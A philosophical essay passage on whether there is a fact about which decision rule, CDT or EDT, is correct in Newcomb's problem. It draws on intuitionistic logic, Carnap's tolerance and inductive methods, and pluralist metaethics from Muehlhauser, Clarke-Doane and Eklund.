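An anti-realist may still want to say what realists say, and mathematics provides a precise model of how she could. Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1933 how to translate every theorem of classical arithmetic into a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not (not-A and not-B)", and "there is an x with F" with "not every x lacks F". This works because statements that begin with "not" behave classically even in intuitionistic logic, where "not not not P" implies "not P".

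The same rewriting preserves part of the proof about irrational powers. An intuitionist won't conclude from it that a suitable pair of numbers exists, but she can conclude that it is impossible for every pair to fail. Her claims are weaker than they sound, so, as Restall points out, she can talk like a classical mathematician in this way without taking on any new metaphysical commitments.

Similarly, an anti-realist could say "some decision rule is correct for this agent" and mean only that it is impossible for every rule to fail for her. This differs from quasi-realism, which starts from attitudes and tries to justify using the realist's sentences. The translation instead gives those sentences a weaker meaning, and realists will object that they meant more.

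Neither classical logic nor the translation guarantees "Either CDT or EDT is correct for her", because that sentence isn't an instance of excluded middle. If her standpoint will never support either rule, both fail for her and the sentence is false even in its weaker sense. Classical logic guarantees only "either CDT is correct for her or it isn't", which holds even if her standpoint doesn't support CDT.

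### Two practices in one subject

Constructive reasoning was a minority interest for most of the twentieth century, but it has become more common with the rise of proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs. Restall discusses two popular ones, Agda and Lean. In both, a proof is a function that takes grounds for the premises and returns a ground for the conclusion. A ground for "A or B" has to include a ground for one of the two, so the core logic is constructive. Mathematicians who want excluded middle can add it as an assumption.

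Restall argues that constructive and classical reasoning are both coherent and useful for different purposes. Constructive reasoning sets a higher standard of evidence, which he compares to that of a criminal court rather than a civil one, but its proofs that something exists also provide a method for finding it. Classical reasoning suits discussions meant to settle an issue, where ruling out "no" is enough to establish "yes". Restall points out that Dummett himself reasons this way in a passage that twice calls something "undeniable" to say that it is true.

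Constructive reasoners also give up direct answers to some questions. If a constructive mathematician knows that she has no grounds for A or for not-A, she can't answer yes or no when someone asks whether A is true. She can say that A is unproved, but Restall thinks this changes the subject from A to the state of our knowledge. The agent with the two boxes is in a similar position if she asks what to do and hears only that she hasn't settled it by reflection yet.

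Restall thinks realism is a good reason to reason classically. If the numbers are a certain way regardless of what we can prove, it would be artificial to limit ourselves to what we can construct. But he finds no good argument from classical reasoning to realism. An anti-realist can reason classically, as the translation of arithmetic shows, and a realist may value constructive proofs for the computations they provide. So a decision theorist who says that CDT must be either correct or incorrect isn't thereby committed to mind-independent normative facts.

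### Where the comparison breaks down

Mathematicians largely agree about what counts as a proof, although Westerståhl is right that it is puzzling that they disagree about basic logic at all. The disagreement causes few problems because a classical mathematician can accept every proof in Bishop's style, which uses fewer assumptions than she does. But neither CDT nor EDT is a more cautious version of the other, and they select different options in Newcomb's problem.

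Brouwer's mathematics offers a closer parallel, because it contradicts classical mathematics outright. He proved that every real-valued function on the interval from 0 to 1 is uniformly continuous, but classical mathematics has functions on that interval that aren't. The usual explanation is that the two sides use words such as "function" and "real number" differently. Perhaps one-boxers and two-boxers also mean different things by "ought". But the agent still has to choose whether to take the open box, whereas a mathematician can study both kinds of function.

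Dummett hoped that intuitionists and classical mathematicians could come to understand each other by starting from statements both know how to decide, such as whether a particular number is prime. The corresponding starting point in decision theory would be ordinary choices, but both rules already fit those.

The comparison also fails because a proof is a proof for everyone. Brouwer's view might seem to conflict with this, since he held that mathematical truths depend on a mind. *A Dilemma for Mathematical Constructivism* gives the example of a child playing hide-and-seek who counts further than her friends ever have. If numbers existed only for those who had constructed them, it would be true for her, but not yet for her friends, that 201 comes after 200. Most readers of Brouwer avoid this by taking him to mean an ideal mind, without any individual's limited memory or lifespan. The paper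 questions whether this position is stable, arguing that constructivists must also say that minds help construct the physical world, since otherwise they can't explain why mathematics applies to it, and that the two claims together turn their view into a form of platonism.

Kantian constructivists about reasons need something like this ideal mind. A mathematician with unlimited time and memory would still be counting the same numbers as the rest of us. But if we take away everything that distinguishes one agent's values from another's, there may be nothing left that favours either decision rule. Anyone can check what follows from a particular agent's standpoint, as they can check a proof, but the result settles only what that agent ought to do.

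Finally, mathematicians can leave a conjecture open if nobody can prove or refute it, but the agent has to choose today. She will leave with one box or both even if her standpoint supports neither choice.

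## If several standards are available, is there still a question of which to use?

By CDT's standard, an agent in Newcomb's problem ought to take both boxes, and by EDT's standard she ought to take only one. One-boxers and two-boxers accept both claims. Someone who thinks there are no mind-independent normative facts might hold that "correct" always means correct by some standard, much as "legal" means legal in some country, and that nothing is left to dispute once everyone has said which standard they mean.

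### Carnap's tolerance

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took this attitude to logic. According to the principle of tolerance he proposed in the 1930s, people may use whatever logic they like as long as they state its rules clearly. A mathematician may adopt intuitionistic logic, for instance, without first showing that classical logic is mistaken.

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap applied a similar idea to disputes about what exists. Once we have a way of talking about physical things, we can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and answer by looking. Carnap called this an internal question because the way of talking, which he called a "framework", comes with methods for answering it. Realists and idealists ask instead whether the world of things as a whole is real. Carnap thought they had argued for centuries without result because they had framed this question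 wrongly. He held that to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the system, so we can't apply the word to the system itself. We can only make a practical decision about whether to talk about physical things in this way.

On this view, "Does CDT select both boxes?" is an internal question, and anyone can work out the answer. "Is CDT correct?" is an external question, which makes sense only as "Shall we use CDT?"

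### Two coherent methods that disagree

Carnap also thought that people could choose among rules for learning from experience. In 1952 he described an infinite family of "inductive methods", which differ in the value of a number called λ (lambda). Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, replacing each one, and knows only that every ball is red or white. If *r* of the first *n* balls were red, and her method treats the two colours alike, the probability that the next ball is red is:

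(*r* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ)

It is as if she had already seen λ other balls, half of them red, before she started. The larger λ is, the more slowly she learns from the real ones. If the first three balls are red, two of Carnap's methods give:

- λ = 2: (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8
- λ = 10: (3 + 5) / (3 + 10) ≈ 0.615

With λ = 2, the formula agrees with Laplace's "rule of succession". Under this rule, an event that has occurred *m* times in a row has a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) of occurring again (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*).

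Both methods obey the laws of probability, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose a ticket costs $70 and pays $100 if the next ball is red. Its expected payout is $80 with λ = 2 and about $62 with λ = 10, so someone who maximises expected money buys it if she uses the first method and declines if she uses the second. The two methods' probabilities get closer as evidence accumulates. After 700 red balls in 1,000 draws, they are 0.6996 and 0.6980, but this doesn't help someone who has to decide about the ticket after seeing three balls.

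Carnap thought she could choose a value of λ much as she would choose a tool, by considering how well it performs, how easy it is to use and even whether she finds it elegant. She could change it later if it disappointed her. But to judge in advance how well a method will perform, she needs a view about the next ball, and the methods give her different views. Suppose she measures a prediction's error by squaring the difference between the probability it gives to red and the outcome, counting red as 1 and white as 0. The expected errors are:

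| Method she uses to judge | Expected error of predicting 0.8 | Expected error of predicting 0.615 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 0.160 | 0.194 |
| λ = 10 | 0.271 | 0.237 |

Each method's prediction has the higher expected accuracy by that method's own probabilities. David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and held that it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind. Under his assumptions, exactly one of Carnap's methods passes this test, but sometimes that method is λ = 0, which projects the observed frequency. Someone using it would be certain after a single red ball that the next one would be red. Lewis concluded that his assumptions, including his measure of accuracy, needed another look. If we use squared error and consider only the next ball, every method passes, so the test can't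 settle which to use.

CDT and EDT are in the same position once the boxes are full, since each ranks its own choice first.

### Pluralism about "should"

Luke Muehlhauser gives a similar answer for moral words in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. He starts with the question of whether a tree that falls with nobody around makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. After saying this, we have no reason to keep arguing about which definition is true. Muehlhauser thinks people also use "should" and "good" in many ways, and he imagines an "austere metaethicist" who answers every moral question by first asking what the speaker means. If the agent with the two boxes asked this metaethicist what she should do, he would presumably say she should take both if she means "what has the best effects?" and one if she means "what would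 be the best news?"

Muehlhauser doesn't think all definitions are equally good. If someone defines sound as fairies flying through the ether, we can reply that there are no such fairies. Some definitions are also more useful than others. In 2006, for example, astronomers replaced the everyday notion of a planet with a more precise one.

Muehlhauser also replies to Moore's open question that if a speaker has stipulated that "good" means having a certain natural property, it is out of place to ask whether something with that property is really good. This is fair, but it only works for people who have stipulated a meaning. The agent may say she doesn't know exactly what she means by "should", and that this is partly why she is asking. Muehlhauser accepts that the austere metaethicist has nothing to offer her. He suspects that no stipulated definition matches what a person intends by "ought",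 and he thinks the mismatch matters more here than with "sound", because moral words are about what we want. So he hopes for an "empathic" metaethics that would explain what is going on in people's minds when they ask such questions.

This might reveal that the agent's question was about effects all along, or that she had never distinguished effects from evidence in using "should", because in ordinary life she hadn't needed to. In the second case, she would know everything about what she meant and still have to decide what to do about the open box.

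### Is there a true model of computation?

The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares decision theories to models of computation, which are mathematical descriptions of what a computer does. People use whichever model suits the problem, such as the Turing machine or the register machine, without asking which is the *true* one. According to the post, arguing about the best decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language, and unlike arguing about the structure of benzene.

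Jessica Taylor, who raised the comparison with early chemistry in the comments, replied that some abstractions are far better than others. She thinks decision theory has already produced several good ones, including probability theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of utility, and the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. She expects more to follow, given how much recent work there has been and how confused people still are.

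Another commenter pointed out that computer scientists do rank models of computation by their power. For example, a finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether an arbitrarily long text has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A Turing machine can do this as well as everything a finite automaton can do. The commenter expected some decision theories to similarly turn out to be "straight up better than others".

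Nobody disputes that Turing machines are more powerful than finite automata, because they can do everything finite automata can. Switching between CDT and EDT, in either direction, always means losing something that one side cares about. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who gives up CDT forgoes $1,000, and one who gives up EDT leaves the group of people who nearly always end up rich.

A later commenter accepted Taylor's comparison only for people who want to predict agents or build useful ones, and doubted that most of the debate is about this. For example, people argue about whether EDT gives *them* a reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the universe. They seem to want to know what to do, and they may not learn that even from an extremely useful abstraction.

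### Where pluralism dissolves a dispute

Justin Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* (2020) explains why pluralism works much better in mathematics. He begins with a problem Paul Benacerraf raised in 1973. If sets exist independently of us and have no effects on us, it is hard to explain how our beliefs about them could be reliable. A pluralist answers that there are many kinds of set-like objects, so mathematicians' beliefs were almost bound to be true of some of them. One example is the axiom of choice, which is roughly the claim that, given any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. The axiom is true of some of these objects and false of others, which Clarke-Doane calls "shmets". People who accept the axiom and people who reject it can both be right, because they are describing different objects.

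The dispute then ends the way the one over Euclid's parallel postulate did. One person studies Euclidean lines, the other studies hyperbolic ones, and they can only argue about how to use the word "line". In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic, so he wouldn't say that Goldbach's conjecture is true of some whole numbers and false of others.

Suppose that pluralism is also true of normative facts. One property, ought-1, depends on an act's effects, and another, ought-2, depends on what the act is evidence for. Both are real, whatever anyone thinks. The agent learns that she ought-1 to take both boxes and ought-2 to take only one, but she still can't do both. Clarke-Doane's own example is someone who ought-1 to kill one person to save five and ought-2 not to. He adds that even an expert who knew everything about language couldn't help by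 announcing that the English word "ought" refers to ought-1. The agent would learn what the word refers to, but she could still wonder which property to follow.

Clarke-Doane concludes that Moore's open question applies more widely than Moore realised, because even the facts about what we ought to do don't settle what to do.

Ramon Das objects that mathematics and ethics don't differ here, because pluralism about sets also leaves open the practical question of which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane accepts that this question remains open but denies that it matters, because mathematicians are looking for truths about mathematical objects, and pluralism provides many of them. But people who deliberate want to know how to act, so it is a serious failing if normative facts don't settle that.

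He also offers a short argument that doesn't assume pluralism. Suppose an agent's knowledge that she ought to take both boxes settled what to do. Then it would still settle the matter if she also learned that, by some other standard, she ought-2 to take one. But knowing both would leave her undecided, so knowing the first never settled it. The argument relies on the logical rule that adding premises never removes a conclusion, and deliberation doesn't obviously follow that rule. For example, knowing that there is a train at noon may settle how a person will travel until she learns that a faster one leaves at one.

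### Rival concepts of "ought"

There will always be other properties that resemble what we ought to do, but most of them needn't worry us. Matti Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, invents one called ought+, which applies to everything we ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. Someone deciding whether to help on a Thursday shouldn't be troubled to learn that she doesn't ought+ to do it, because she can reply that she wanted to know what she *ought* to do. Eklund thinks Clarke-Doane hasn't shown why she couldn't say the same about ought-2.

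Eklund looks for a rival that she can't dismiss so easily. He starts from a concept's normative role, which is how people use it in deciding what to do. He imagines a community whose language is very like English. Their word "ought" has the same normative role as ours, but it applies to different acts. Both communities may know all the truths that they can state with their own word. We ought to use our concept, and they ought* to use theirs, where the asterisk marks their meaning. To ask which concept is the better guide, we need a word like "better" or "should", and they have their own versions of those words too. Tristram McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

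One-boxers and two-boxers probably aren't two such communities. Eklund requires the word to have its role through the conventions of the language, not just through its users' beliefs. A town of utilitarians might use "right" for whatever produces the most happiness and still mean what everyone else means by it. One-boxers and two-boxers learned "ought" from the same people and seem to contradict each other when they use it, so they may well share a single concept and disagree about where it applies. But we can imagine one community whose conventions tie "ought" to effects and another whose conventions tie it to evidence. Members of the two communities could agree on every fact, including every fact about ought and ought*, and still take different numbers of boxes.

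Realists face this problem too, though it doesn't refute realism. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) distinguishes two kinds of realist. A "mere" realist believes only that there are mind-independent normative facts, so she can accept facts about ought and facts about ought* without claiming anything further. An "ardent" realist also believes that reality itself favours some acts over others. For her, it isn't enough that two-boxers are right about ought if one-boxers would be equally right about ought*.

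An ardent realist might say that one of the two concepts is privileged. Eklund asks whether "privileged" is itself a normative word. If it is, the other community has its own word, "privileged*", which applies to its own concept. If it isn't, it is hard to see why the privilege should matter to someone deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, repeats Eklund's example of two communities that apply "tasty" to different foods. Even if all the foods one community likes contained a particular chemical element, so that its word picked out a more natural category, we wouldn't conclude that its members have better taste.

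One could also deny that the second community is possible by claiming that any word with the same normative role must refer to the same property. Eklund finds it mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could fix its reference so precisely. Even if it does, a third community might use concepts with a somewhat different role, and we could ask whether to use theirs. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this reply wouldn't secure ardent realism anyway, and that ardent realists should answer Eklund by other means.

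### What could settle which rule to use?

If a further fact settles which standard to use, a two-boxer can tell a one-boxer that he is mistaken, even if he has made no mistake about the boxes, the predictor or his own desires. This fact must concern more than ought-1, since he may agree that he ought-1 to take both boxes. Once she has found it, he can still ask what to do about it. A realist may answer that this question is confused, because knowing what one ought to do just *is* knowing what to do. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If "settles what to do" describes a relation between knowledge and choice, there will be a rival relation, settling*, which connects knowledge of ought* with choice in the same way. If it instead expresses a commitment to act, the realist has conceded that a commitment settles what to do.

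Clarke-Doane therefore thinks that only a view like Gibbard's, on which deciding what one ought to do is a kind of planning, avoids the problem. Eklund discusses a variation in which there are facts about ought and ought*, but "What shall I do?" calls for a decision rather than a belief. A decision ends the deliberation because the agent can't carry out two incompatible plans. Clarke-Doane infers that practical questions are objective in a way that questions of pure geometry aren't, since we can't dissolve them by letting each side have its own answer. But the fact that the agent can't do both shows only that she has to decide, not that one decision is better. A diner who can order only one main course can't dissolve her question that way either, and that doesn't make one of the dishes the right one to order.

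If a plan settles the matter, a two-boxer who criticises a one-boxer is rejecting his choice on the basis of her plan for situations like his. She can give him her reasons and try to get him to share the plan, but she can't point to anything he has overlooked. Eklund reports that Camil Golub, an expressivist, thinks we can also argue in the ordinary way that our claims about what people "ought" to do are true and a rival community's are false. Eklund asks what would make our claims true rather than theirs. If the answer is how the world is, or the role of the word "ought", realists could have given the same answer, and it faces the same difficulties for expressivists as for realists.

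A more modest suggestion is that the agent's purposes settle which rule to use. Huber (2017) defends a view of this kind about reasoning in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, arguing that we can justify induction by deductive means relative to one end, and deduction by inductive means relative to another. This seems the natural way to develop Carnap's idea that choosing a framework is a practical matter. Someone choosing a language, or a value of λ, can weigh the advantages of each option using whatever decision rule she already has.

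But CDT and EDT are themselves rules for making practical decisions. If the agent asks which of them it would be best to use now that the boxes are full, she needs a decision rule to answer, and CDT and EDT give different answers. Carnap's proposal turns a theoretical question into a practical one, which usually helps a lot but helps very little here. Her other purposes might still give her a reason to choose one. For example, if she wants a rule that is easy to apply and finds it hard to work out what causes what, she has some reason to prefer EDT. On this account, a two-boxer can criticise a one-boxer only if leaving the open box defeats the one-boxer's own aims.

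Perhaps nothing settles which standard to use. Eklund suspects that the further question about which concept to follow is a "chimera", and that there are just facts about ought and facts about ought*. The agent still has to act, but that doesn't guarantee that the further question has an answer. A shopper choosing between two identical cereal boxes has to take one, though there is no fact about which one to take. But the agent's options, unlike the boxes, don't look identical to her, and neither CDT nor EDT treats them as equally good.

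Clarke-Doane suggests that people may not need normative knowledge to decide. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can help, but she doesn't have to check that helping would be good. This is plausible when the ordinary facts incline a person toward one option, but in Newcomb's problem they incline many people toward both. Someone who is torn must either find something else she cares about or simply pick.

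If nothing settles which standard to use, a two-boxer is in much the same position as an error theorist. She can correct a one-boxer only on his facts, his arithmetic or his consistency. If he knows the facts and consistently chooses by evidence, she can only say that he ought-1 to have taken both boxes, and he already agrees with that.
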